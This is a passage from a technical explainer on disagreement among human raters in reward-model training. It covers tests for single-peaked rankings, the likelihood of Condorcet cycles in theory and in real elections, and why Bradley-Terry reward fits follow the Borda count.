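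That gain now looks unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify them by these marks alone. Correcting the error cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues report that the error had affected LoRe's published figures, citing their correspondence with its developers.

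*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific estimate of the number of dimensions. On PRISM, its model's accuracy improved little beyond six base rewards, and the curve showing how much each further dimension contributed to the data also bent at six. Six dimensions would leave plenty of room for cycles. But PRISM's participants rarely rated the same responses, so the researchers used language models to simulate the participants and supply 50 preferences per prompt. The estimate may therefore reflect how language models simulate differences between people. It also depends on the amount of data, since fitting more weights takes more answers and each rater's weights came from only 40.

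Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized responses to the language model's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The researchers didn't compare responses personalized for a volunteer with ones personalized for someone else, so some of the gain could have come from changes that most volunteers would have liked. The result therefore doesn't establish how much the volunteers' preferences differed.

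Eldagla and colleagues made that comparison by splitting each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then switching off the personal part to measure what it added. The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Switching off the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. On both this dataset and PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else. For new users, learning personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

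The method can find personal differences when they are strong. In a simulated population of 60 raters with different tastes, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction, but the method matched only about half of the raters to their own tastes. When the researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues say the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their representation of the responses doesn't capture.

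Collecting more answers from the same few people would not solve the problem. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the wider population. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when that number is fixed, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater. This design suits a developer who wants to predict a population's choices, but a test for cycles needs many raters to judge the same responses.

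Small panels also limit how many dimensions a study can detect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured the effective number of dimensions in human raters' disagreement and got values from 2.10 to 2.52. Only three raters judged each item, so the measure could not exceed 3. Three raters who always agreed would score 1, and three who answered independently at random would score about 3. Much of the apparent dimensionality could therefore be noise.

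Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction predicted only about 67% of choices in Community Alignment, so their result doesn't establish that raters share a single ranking, which would rule out cycles. The other third of choices could be careless answers or real disagreement that the model can't represent. If the disagreement is real, the majority preferences could still contain cycles.

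## How can ratings be tested for single-peakedness?

Personalized reward models estimate raters' positions from noisy choices, so the estimates depend on the model. With a complete ranking from every rater, a developer can check directly whether one axis fits all the rankings. If the developer already has an axis in mind, such as length, they can easily check each ranking against it separately. Without one, they could try every possible axis, but the number of axes grows from 60 for five responses to about 1.8 million for ten. A faster method builds the axis from the rankings.

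### Building the axis from the ends inward

Elkind and colleagues present an algorithm that relies on the fact that only the ends of an axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking. They illustrate it with three raters and five responses:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | e | e | d |
| Second | d | d | e |
| Third | b | c | c |
| Fourth | c | b | a |
| Worst | a | a | b |

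1. Response a comes last for raters 1 and 2, and b comes last for rater 3, so a and b must be the two ends. The mirror image of an axis fits the same rankings, so we can put a on the left and b on the right.
2. Cross out a and b. Response c now comes last in every ranking, so it must go next to a or next to b. If it went next to b, it would lie between b and e, and rater 1 prefers both of those to c. That would be a valley, so c goes next to a. Raters 2 and 3 prefer c to both a and b, so either place would suit them.
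3. Only d and e remain. Every rater prefers both of them to c and b, so they can go in either order.

The rankings are therefore single-peaked on the axis a, c, d, e, b and on the axis a, c, e, d, b. If every rater had ranked the same response last at the start, the algorithm would have placed it at either end of the axis, removed it from the rankings and repeated the check on the remaining responses.

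The algorithm reports failure if three responses come last at the same stage, because only two places are open. It also reports failure if two raters' rankings force the same response to opposite sides, or if two responses need the same place. Its running time is proportional to the number of raters times the number of responses, which is about as long as it takes to read the rankings.

The axis may not be unique. If all raters have the same top two responses, in any order, reversing the stretch of the axis that those responses occupy gives another valid axis. The same holds for a shared top three, and so on, and every valid axis can be reached through such reversals. Here all three raters have d and e as their top two, so the rankings don't determine whether d belongs to the left of e. A developer who wants to interpret an axis as, for example, running from blunt to tactful should first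 check which parts of the order the rankings determine.

An older method, which John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published in 1986, uses a table of 0s and 1s with a column for each response. Each rater has one row with a 1 for their favourite, another with 1s for their top two, another with 1s for their top three, and so on. The profile is single-peaked exactly when the columns can be ordered so that the 1s in every row are side by side. This method is slower, but it also works when raters give tied rankings.

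### Two patterns that prove failure

When no axis exists, a developer can prove it with a handful of rankings. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer showed in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked if and only if it contains neither of two patterns. Chen and colleagues state them compactly:

- Three raters and three responses: each of the three responses comes last of the three for a different rater.
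- Two raters and four responses: one rater prefers a to b and b to c, the other prefers c to b and b to a, and both prefer d to b.

Condorcet's three raters form the three-rater pattern. In the two-rater pattern, the first rater ranks c last among a, b and c, and the second ranks a last, so b must lie between a and c. If d is on c's side of b, the first rater has a valley at b, between a and d. If d is on a's side, the second rater has a valley at b, between d and c.

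In the earlier example, one rater ranks four responses a, b, c, d and the other ranks them d, b, c, a. These rankings contain the two-rater pattern. Both raters prefer b to c, and they disagree about whether a or d is best.

A developer can also use the patterns to investigate why the ratings are not single-peaked. A rater who appears in every instance may have misread the instructions, and a response that appears in every instance may differ from the others in some way unrelated to the axis.

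### Measuring the distance from single-peakedness

Large profiles rarely fit an axis exactly, so researchers have defined several measures of how far a profile is from fitting one. For example, the five raters ranked five answers of different lengths. In the version where rater 3 likes extremes and ranks them E, A, D, B, C, the other four raters fit the axis from A to E.

| Measure | Distance from the length axis in the example | Difficulty when the axis is unknown |
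|---|---|---|
| Fewest raters to remove | 1 (rater 3) | NP-complete |
| Fewest responses to remove for everyone | 2 (D and E) | Polynomial |
| Most responses to ignore in any one ranking | 2 (A and B, for rater 3) | NP-complete |
| Fewest swaps of neighbours in the rankings | 4 (turning rater 3's ranking into E, D, C, B, A) | NP-complete |
| Fewest axes, if groups of raters may have their own | 2 | Polynomial for two axes, NP-complete for three or more |

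A computer can solve a polynomial problem in a time that grows as some fixed power of the amount of data. No known method always does this for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Elkind and colleagues report a fast method that approximates the first measure, removing at most twice as many raters as necessary.

The choice of measure depends on why the profile might not be single-peaked. Removing raters makes sense if a few people misunderstood the task, and removing responses makes sense if one answer contains a glaring error. Using several axes makes sense if some raters judge by length and others by tone.

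These difficulty results matter less for language model responses, because the problem is hard only when each rater ranks many of them. For a fixed axis, a developer can find the fewest raters to remove by counting those whose rankings don't fit it. Polynomial-time methods also exist for finding the fewest swaps or the fewest responses to remove. Five responses have only 60 possible axes, so the developer can run the calculation on each one and take the best result.

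### Nearly single-peaked profiles can still cycle

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) points out that Condorcet's paradox can occur at a distance of one from single-peakedness, so a small distance does not guarantee a coherent majority. Condorcet's three raters are at that distance by every measure in the table that counts removals or swaps. Removing any rater or any response makes their profile single-peaked, and so does swapping a and b in the ranking c, a, b.

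One rater in three is a large exception, but a much smaller share can have the same effect. Suppose 100 raters rank three responses:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst | Fits the axis a, b, c? |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | a, b, c | Yes |
| 49 | b, c, a | Yes |
| 2 | c, a, b | No |

The axis fits 98% of the raters, but the majority preferences still form a cycle: a beats b by 51 to 49, b beats c by 98 to 2, and c beats a by 51 to 49. There is therefore no Condorcet winner.

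No threshold short of 100% would rule out a majority cycle. In a note to *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) give a general example in which one rater who doesn't fit the axis is enough to create one. For instance, suppose that out of 1,001 raters, 500 rank the responses a, b, c, another 500 rank them b, c, a, and the last ranks them c, a, b. The axis a, b, c fits 99.9% of the raters, but majorities still prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

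In both cases the raters who fit the axis are evenly split on two of the three pairs, so the exceptions decide those two contests. If k raters don't fit, and among the others the winner of every contest leads by more than k votes, the exceptions can't reverse or tie any result. The majority order is then the same as it would be without them, and it is coherent. A developer should therefore compare the number of exceptions with the smallest margin among the raters who fit, rather than rely only on the percentage who fit.

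Merging similar responses is a partial exception to this pattern. Suppose every rater ranks two paraphrases of an answer next to each other, and the profile becomes single-peaked once we treat them as one response. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* shows that a weak Condorcet winner must then exist. The two paraphrases have the same results against every other response, so separating them can't create a cycle, but three paraphrases could form a cycle among themselves.

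### When exceptions cancel out

The examples show what can happen, but they depend on carefully chosen numbers. In *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, Niemi (1969) asked how likely a cycle is when only some raters fit a common axis. He considered three responses and assumed that each rater is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings.

With three raters, his figures are easy to check. There is a 77.8% chance that all three fit the same axis, which rules out a cycle. In the remaining 22.2% of cases, each rater ranks a different response last, so the best axis fits only two of them. A quarter of those cases contain a cycle, so the overall chance of a cycle is about 5.6%.

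Feld and Grofman report that in Niemi's simulations, cycles became less likely as the share of raters with single-peaked preferences on the same axis rose. Once that share exceeded 67%, the chance of a coherent majority approached certainty as the group grew.

The 67% figure is the lowest possible for three responses, so it isn't evidence of substantial agreement. Three responses have three possible axes, depending on which response is in the middle. A ranking fits an axis unless its last choice is in the middle, so every ranking fits two of the three axes. The best axis must therefore fit at least two thirds of the rankings in any group. For five responses, the minimum is about 13%.

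Feld and Grofman explain the result by cancelling opposite rankings. A rater who ranks the responses a, b, c and one who ranks them c, b, a disagree on every pair, so removing both raters leaves every margin unchanged. After all such pairs of raters are removed, at most three of the six rankings remain. Leaving ties aside, the majority relation is transitive if and only if either the remaining rankings are single-peaked or more than half the remaining raters share one ranking.

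Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters fit the axis a, b, c and are spread evenly over its four rankings. The other 200 are split evenly between the rankings a, c, b and c, a, b. The opposite rankings, b, c, a and b, a, c, have 200 raters each, so all 200 exceptions cancel out and everyone left fits the axis. In the example with 100 raters, nobody holds the ranking b, a, c, so nothing cancels the two exceptions.

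How reassuring Niemi's result is therefore depends on who the exceptions are. Raters who click at random tend to cancel one another out, but raters who share an unusual view do not. Feld and Grofman call the assumption that all rankings are equally likely unreasonable. They think it makes cycles look more common than they are, because even a small group of raters with a coherent order will prevail if everyone else's preferences are random. That would protect a developer from cycles, but the collective ranking would reflect a small minority's views. Feld and Grofman also note that cycles are no longer ruled out if there are several such groups, each with a different axis.

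### Rankings with gaps and ties

All these tests use complete rankings, whereas most preference data for language models consists of a few comparisons per rater. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call such data possibly single-peaked if we can fill in the missing preferences so that the completed profile is single-peaked. How hard this is to check depends on what is missing:

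- If raters give rankings with ties, such as those implied by scores from 1 to 5, the problem is polynomial, and the table of zeros and ones solves it.
- If raters give an arbitrary set of consistent pairwise comparisons, which mathematicians call a partial order, the problem is NP-complete. This is true even if one rater supplies a complete ranking.
- If the axis is given in advance, the problem is polynomial for partial orders too.

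A developer with only a few responses per prompt can try every axis. Sparse data are a bigger problem, because they can pass the test without providing evidence of single-peakedness. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data always pass, because a rater who prefers a to b could have a peak at a on any axis. Suppose 300 raters each compare one pair, with 100 raters per pair. Two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The majorities form a cycle, yet the data are possibly single-peaked on every axis.

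A rater's comparisons reveal a valley only if the rater prefers two responses to the same third one. The three-rater pattern therefore requires two comparisons from each of three people, and the two-rater pattern requires three comparisons from each of two people. If either pattern appears in incomplete data, no axis fits, however we fill the gaps. There may also be no axis that fits when neither pattern appears, because completing one rater's ranking may force a choice that conflicts with another's.

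Fitzsimmons and Lackner warn that possible single-peakedness also provides a weaker guarantee. Elkind and colleagues give an example from Peter Fishburn with five raters. One ranks the responses b, a, c, two rank them c, b, a, and two put a first and call b and c equally good. Breaking the ties in favour of b would make every ranking single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. But if we leave the ties in place, b beats a by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats b by 2 to 1. The cycle arises because the two raters who would have made b beat c abstain from that comparison.

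A developer should record "no preference" separately from "not asked", because filling in a missing answer is reasonable if the rater has a preference that nobody collected, but not if the rater is indifferent.

### What a sample of raters can establish

A developer may want to learn about all users by asking only some of them. *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling* (Dey, Nath and Shakya, 2019) studies what a random sample can show if each sampled rater gives a complete ranking.

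A sample can't reliably give the exact number of exceptions. Suppose half of a large population ranks the responses a, b, c, and almost everyone else ranks them a, c, b. If one person ranks them c, b, a, removing that person makes the profile single-peaked. If two people do, both must be removed. To tell these two cases apart reliably, a sample would have to include a fixed share of the population, however large the population is.

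The task becomes feasible if the developer only needs to distinguish two clearly different cases. Let ε be the largest share of exceptions that counts as close to single-peaked, and ε′ the smallest share that counts as far from it. For m responses and a chance of error δ, Dey and colleagues prove that a sufficient sample size is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)^2}\left(2^m m^2 \log^2 m + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

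The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Halving the gap between ε and ε′ quadruples the required sample, and each extra response more than doubles the first term in the brackets. Much smaller samples can distinguish a population that mostly fits an axis from one whose rankings are completely random, but few developers would suspect that their raters' preferences are completely random.

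Sampling raters doesn't work for counting the responses that must be removed to make the rankings fit an axis. Dey and colleagues prove that the required sample grows in proportion to the number of raters, even if the developer only wants to distinguish a perfect fit from a profile that requires removing many responses. A response has to fit every rater's ranking, so a few raters missing from the sample can change the answer.

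If the developer fixes the axis in advance, an ordinary poll can estimate the share of raters who fit it. If all 300 raters in a random sample fit the axis, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the population doesn't. By the earlier safeguard, this result supports a coherent majority only if no contest is very close.

### What data to collect

Testing for single-peakedness requires the same raters to judge the same set of at least three responses to a prompt, because any ranking of two responses fits any axis. A fit from a small panel is weak evidence, since it could easily arise by chance. If raters ranked three responses at random, some axis would fit all their rankings 78% of the time with three raters, 38% with five and 5% with ten. Adding responses makes the test more demanding, because a smaller share of the possible rankings fits any one axis.

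If the developer has no axis in mind, collecting complete rankings is safest. Sorting five responses by pairwise comparison takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, and sorting ten takes at least 22. The developer can then find the axis that best fits half of the raters and measure how well it fits the other half. Using the same raters for both steps would exaggerate the fit, because five responses have 60 possible axes and one may fit well by chance.

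If the axis is known, fewer comparisons are enough. Elkind and colleagues prove that any ranking with a valley has one among three neighbouring responses on the axis, so each rater needs to compare only neighbours. For five responses ordered by length from A to E, the comparisons are A with B, B with C, C with D and D with E. A single-peaked rater prefers the longer response in each pair up to the peak and the shorter one after it. A rater who prefers the shorter response in one pair and the longer response in a later pair has a valley. If no rater has a valley, the four comparisons also identify each rater's peak, and with an odd number of raters the median peak is the Condorcet winner.

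Another method also uses four comparisons but can't test whether a rater's ranking is single-peaked on the axis. It asks the rater to compare the responses at the two ends of the axis, puts the less preferred one last, and repeats with the remaining responses. Because the response ranked last at each step comes from an end, the resulting ranking is always single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues describe the method as an efficient way to collect rankings that are already known to be single-peaked.

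Finally, the developer should repeat some comparisons to see how often raters contradict themselves. Suppose a rater prefers shorter answers throughout, but gives the wrong answer to each comparison 10% of the time. The four neighbouring comparisons would then show a false valley about 26% of the time. Without an estimate of the error rate, a developer could conclude that raters have no common axis when they do have one and are just slightly careless.

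## How common are majority cycles and single-peaked preferences?

A developer without complete rankings can't test for cycles, but can still estimate how likely one is. Mathematicians have calculated that random rankings often produce cycles, but political scientists studying real votes have found that large elections almost never do.

### If every ranking is equally likely

Most calculations use Niemi's assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, that each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three responses can be ranked in 6 ways, so three raters have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. The raters can hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, in 6 ways and the reverse rankings in another 6, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%.

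The chance rises to 6.9% with five raters and approaches 8.8% as the group grows. To see why, consider how one rater treats response a. The rater is equally likely to put a above both b and c, below both, or between them. Response a's results against b and c therefore tend to go together, with a correlation of 1/3. In a large group the two margins follow a bell curve, and the chance that a wins both contests is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. Any of the three responses could be the winner, so the chance that there is none is

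$$1 - 3\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\right) \approx 0.088$$

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of responses, matching one Niemi and Herbert Weisberg published in 1968. The large-group figure is very accurate even for moderate odd numbers of raters. The table shows how quickly the problem grows with the number of responses.

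| Responses | No Condorcet winner, 3 raters | No Condorcet winner, very many raters | Average number of trios that cycle, very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 23.9% | 36.9% | 3.1 |
| 9 | 29.9% | 45.5% | 7.4 |

With four or more responses, a cycle can also occur among the responses that a winner beats, so a cycle is more likely than having no winner. Nine responses contain 84 trios, each with an 8.8% chance of cycling, so 7.4 trios cycle on average.

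Cycles are less likely if we treat every way of dividing the raters among the rankings as equally likely, rather than every ranking as equally likely for each rater. This makes lopsided groups more common. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, quote a formula by William Gehrlein for this case. For three responses and an odd number of raters, it implies a 3.6% chance of a cycle with three raters, rising towards 6.25% as the group grows. Liu and colleagues got about 6% from a simulation under the same assumption.

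### When there are many responses

Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture, with at least three raters and m responses,

$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 m}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

With three raters, we can see why this happens by dividing the responses into separate trios. Each trio has a 1/18 chance of a cycle, and how the raters order one trio doesn't affect how they order another. Nine responses make three trios, so the chance that at least one cycles is 1 − (17/18)³, or about 16%. The true chance is higher because cycles can also mix responses from different trios, but even this underestimate passes 95% at 159 responses.

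Impartial culture treats all responses as equally popular, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A rater fills in the ranking from the top, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. For three responses,

$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b + \lambda_c} \times \frac{\lambda_b}{\lambda_b + \lambda_c}$$

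If the weights of a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1, the ranking a, b, c has a probability of 38% and the reverse ranking 5%. Every ranking is possible because all the weights are positive, whereas single-peakedness on a fixed axis rules out most rankings. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to raters who share an axis.

Under the Luce model, a rater prefers a to b with probability λₐ/(λₐ + λ_b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as its score. If the weights all differ, the population's majority preferences follow the weights and contain no cycle, and a reward model could represent them exactly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three raters have a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle, while 101 raters have a chance below 0.1%. The cycles disappear if a developer adds raters for a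 fixed set of responses, whereas Liu and colleagues keep the number of raters fixed and add responses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their theorem supports this for the preferences of a fixed panel over a very large set of responses, but not for the population from which the Luce model draws that panel.

The number of responses ranked in practice is also much smaller. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few. The theorem is hard to apply to every response a language model might produce, even though a reward model must score them all, including the many that nobody has ranked. It requires all the weights to stay within a fixed range as the number of responses grows, and the constants depend on that range. The full set would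 include gibberish that almost nobody prefers to a sensible answer, so its weights would vary enormously.

### How fast the chance of a winner falls

A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as responses are added, but much more slowly than a cycle-free ranking does. Sauermann found the exact rate under impartial culture for an odd number of raters in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022). With three raters and a large number of responses m, the chance of a winner is approximately proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling m roughly halves it. With five raters it is approximately proportional to m^(−2/3), and the exponent approaches −1 as the number of raters grows.

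Liu and colleagues proved that the same rates hold in the Luce model, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of m. Even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, the chance that at least one rival beats it approaches one as the number of rivals grows. The chance of a winner still falls to zero if some raters have arbitrary preferences, provided that more than half follow the model.

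### Is equal likelihood the worst case?

Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman argued in 2003 that impartial culture is close to a worst case for cycles. It assumes a population evenly split on every pair of responses, so chance alone decides which response wins in a sample. In most real populations, one response in a pair is more popular than the other, and a large sample will usually show the same preference. For example, if 55% of the population prefers a to b, a random sample of 1,001 raters has less than a 0.1% chance of putting b ahead. A large sample will then contain a cycle only if the population's majorities form one.

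If a population is split equally between Condorcet's three rankings, the chance of a cycle in a sample approaches 100% as the sample grows, far above the 8.8% under impartial culture. Sauermann describes an even more extreme distribution for large numbers of responses, m. With three raters, the chance of a winner under this distribution falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m under impartial culture, and no other distribution gives a lower chance. So impartial culture makes cycles more common than they are in populations with a coherent majority order, but it isn't the worst case.

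Close contests are another exception. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) examines large groups of random rankings in which every pairwise vote is nearly tied. The contests then behave like independent coin tosses. With three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. With five responses, only 120 of the 1,024 outcomes form a ranking, so the chance is 88%. This could be relevant to language models, because several responses sampled from one model may be almost equally good. But a cycle among nearly tied responses does less harm, since none is much less popular than another.

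Majority cycles are usually less common under more structured assumptions about voters' preferences. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig in which 15 voters had positions in a space and judged candidates by distance. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates but only 59% with 50.

### Cycles in real votes

Researchers have found a few majority cycles in legislatures. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists several, including one that William Riker claimed occurred among amendments to a 1953 agricultural spending bill in the US House of Representatives. Other researchers found similar cases in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. These examples show that cycles occur, but not how often, because researchers picked them out for being unusual.

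Estimating how often majority cycles occur requires examining many elections, chosen regardless of their results. The largest such study, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The surveys covered about 424,000 people, or roughly 1,700 per election, who rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where the ratings were equal, and counted how many people preferred each option in every pair.

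A cycle left one of the 41 presidential elections without a Condorcet winner, in Peru in 2011. This happened in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. If voters had ranked the contenders at random, without ties, we would expect at least 22 of the 253 elections to lack a Condorcet winner, even with only three contenders in each.

To test whether the result depended on who happened to be sampled, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the new samples had a cycle. For the Peruvian presidential election, which had a cycle in the original sample, about 74% of the new samples gave a coherent order, and the cycle disappeared after correcting for voter groups under-represented in the survey. Only four elections had cycles below a Condorcet winner.

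Barbaro and Kurella put any party that a respondent hadn't rated at the bottom of that person's ranking, which could have created agreement about obscure parties. But giving these parties the median rating instead made little difference. The study covers only parties and candidates that the surveys asked about. It omits most US presidential elections because respondents had rated only two candidates.

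Barbaro and Kurella's review of earlier work identifies only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. It also includes a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. In most of them, no party strictly beat every other, but all 196 had at least one party that no other party beat, so the results aren't evidence of cycles at the top.

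Condorcet winners seem to be less common in smaller votes. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers examined non-political polls on an online voting service he runs. A Condorcet winner existed in 83% of polls with at least ten votes, and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. We would expect this difference if chance causes many of the failures in small groups. Ties probably cause some of them too, since an even number of voters can split equally on a pair.

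Studies of actual ballots are harder to compare. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, found coherent majority orders in six of seven elections. Voters in these elections had marked only the candidates they approved of, so the researchers reconstructed the rankings with a statistical model. Landsman reported in *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area* that every ranked-choice election held in the San Francisco Bay Area up to that point had a Condorcet winner. He wrote for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but anyone with the ballots can check the count.

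### Few real profiles are single-peaked

A shared left-right axis among voters could explain the lack of cycles. According to a primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, preferences in partisan elections largely line up this way. However, complete rankings seldom fit an axis exactly.

In 2013, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier studied two contests in the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 ballots. Boehmer and Schaar (2022) report in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* that no single axis made even 5% of the ballots single-peaked in either contest. Allowing different groups of voters to have their own axes didn't help much, because covering every ballot took more than 36 axes in one contest and more than 263 in the other.

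Placing the candidates on two axes at once fitted far more of the ballots. Such a fit isn't automatic with nine candidates, so it is evidence about the voters, but it doesn't rule out majority cycles.

Other collections give similar results. Boehmer and Schaar cite work by Nicholas Mattei in which only 0.03% of elections among three or four films, constructed from Netflix users' ratings, were single-peaked. They also cite a study by Regenwetter and colleagues that found no sign of single-peakedness or similar restrictions in American Psychological Association presidential elections with five candidates.

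Boehmer and Schaar also ran their own test on 12 datasets. Most of the "voters" were not people. In one dataset, each vote was a weekly ranking of tennis players, and in another, each was the order of Formula 1 drivers by their time on one lap. They drew 500 elections from each dataset, with 30 votes and 15 candidates per election. Of these 6,000 elections, 1.3% were single-peaked, 2.3% were single-crossing and 1.6% were group-separable. Half of the elections would have needed at least 23 of their 30 votes removed to become single-peaked.

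Yet 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. The rest include ties as well as cycles, because each election had an even number of votes. The share with a winner was about 96% in datasets where the votes were nearly identical, such as successive weekly rankings, but only 37% for cities ranked by different measures of quality of life. Those measures often conflict, since large cities tend to have both more healthcare and more pollution.

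Of the 79 single-peaked elections, 77 came from rankings of professional fighters that changed little from week to week. Boehmer and Schaar found that in most of the single-peaked elections the rankings nearly agreed, with the favourites close together on the axis. Black had in mind a different case, in which voters agree about the axis but disagree about the best position on it.

Lackner and Lackner's calculations show how easily agreement alone can make rankings single-peaked. In one of their models, each rater either ranks at random or copies an earlier rater, and the second rater copies the first about half the time. Ten raters' rankings of five responses then fit some axis at least 43% of the time. If all the raters rank independently and at random, the chance is at most about one in nine million.

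Single-peakedness therefore can't be the main reason cycles are so rare. Many profiles that aren't single-peaked on any axis still have clear majorities, or contain exceptions that cancel each other out.

### Preferences between AI responses

No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles or single-peaked profiles in human preferences between AI responses. Such a count is difficult with the usual datasets because few raters compare the same set of three or more responses.

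The closest available figure comes from evaluations that score language models on several performance measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the measures as voters and the models as candidates. It uses results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three of the models.

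This figure is weak evidence about human raters. Accuracy and speed often conflict, as do the measures of city life, whereas raters who follow the same instructions may agree on most pairs. The counting method also makes cycles easy to find, because a subject counts as cyclic if any of the 20 ways to choose three of the six measures gives a cycle among any three models. Three voters who rank many options at random are very likely to produce at least one cycle, as Liu and colleagues' theorem illustrates.

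Election results are a better guide to human disagreement, but they may make cycles look rarer than they are in preference data. Surveys of voters have over a thousand respondents, who compare parties they have known for years, while a developer may have three or five raters per prompt, who compare responses they have just read. With so few raters, cycles can arise by chance even if the population's majority preferences have none. Having more raters compare the same responses would remove most of these chance cycles, but not a cycle in the population's preferences.

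## What does reward-model training do with raters who disagree?

Even if raters' majority preferences are coherent, a reward model trained on their comparisons may not learn them. Standard training pools all the comparisons without recording who made each one, then finds the scores that best predict the pool. When raters disagree, those scores amount to the result of a Borda count rather than a majority vote.

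### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input. The rater's identity is one example. Let P(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and let σ(r(a) − r(b)) be the share that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their scores. The proof has three steps:

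1. At the best fit, a small change in the score of any response a doesn't improve the predictions. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a, b)$$

2. The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left side is the same total as the model predicts it. The fit therefore gets each response's total wins right, even if it gets individual contests wrong.
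3. Add 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also tied with a copy of itself. The left side is now the predicted total for a response with score r(a) against the full set of responses. This total rises with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

The result is older than language models. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the equation in the first step appears in work by Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

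The proof assumes that the developer compares every pair equally often and has enough data to know the true shares. It also assumes that the model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Finally, it assumes that a best fit exists, which is false if one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't affect the ranking.

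Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption about pairs. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the fit ranks each response by its chance of beating another draw from that distribution. Comparisons with more common responses therefore have more weight in the ranking.

### A single-peaked profile with the wrong winner

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose between red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. Nobody ranks R last, so the profile is single-peaked on the axis G, R, B. The median peak is B, which beats each of the others 3 to 2.

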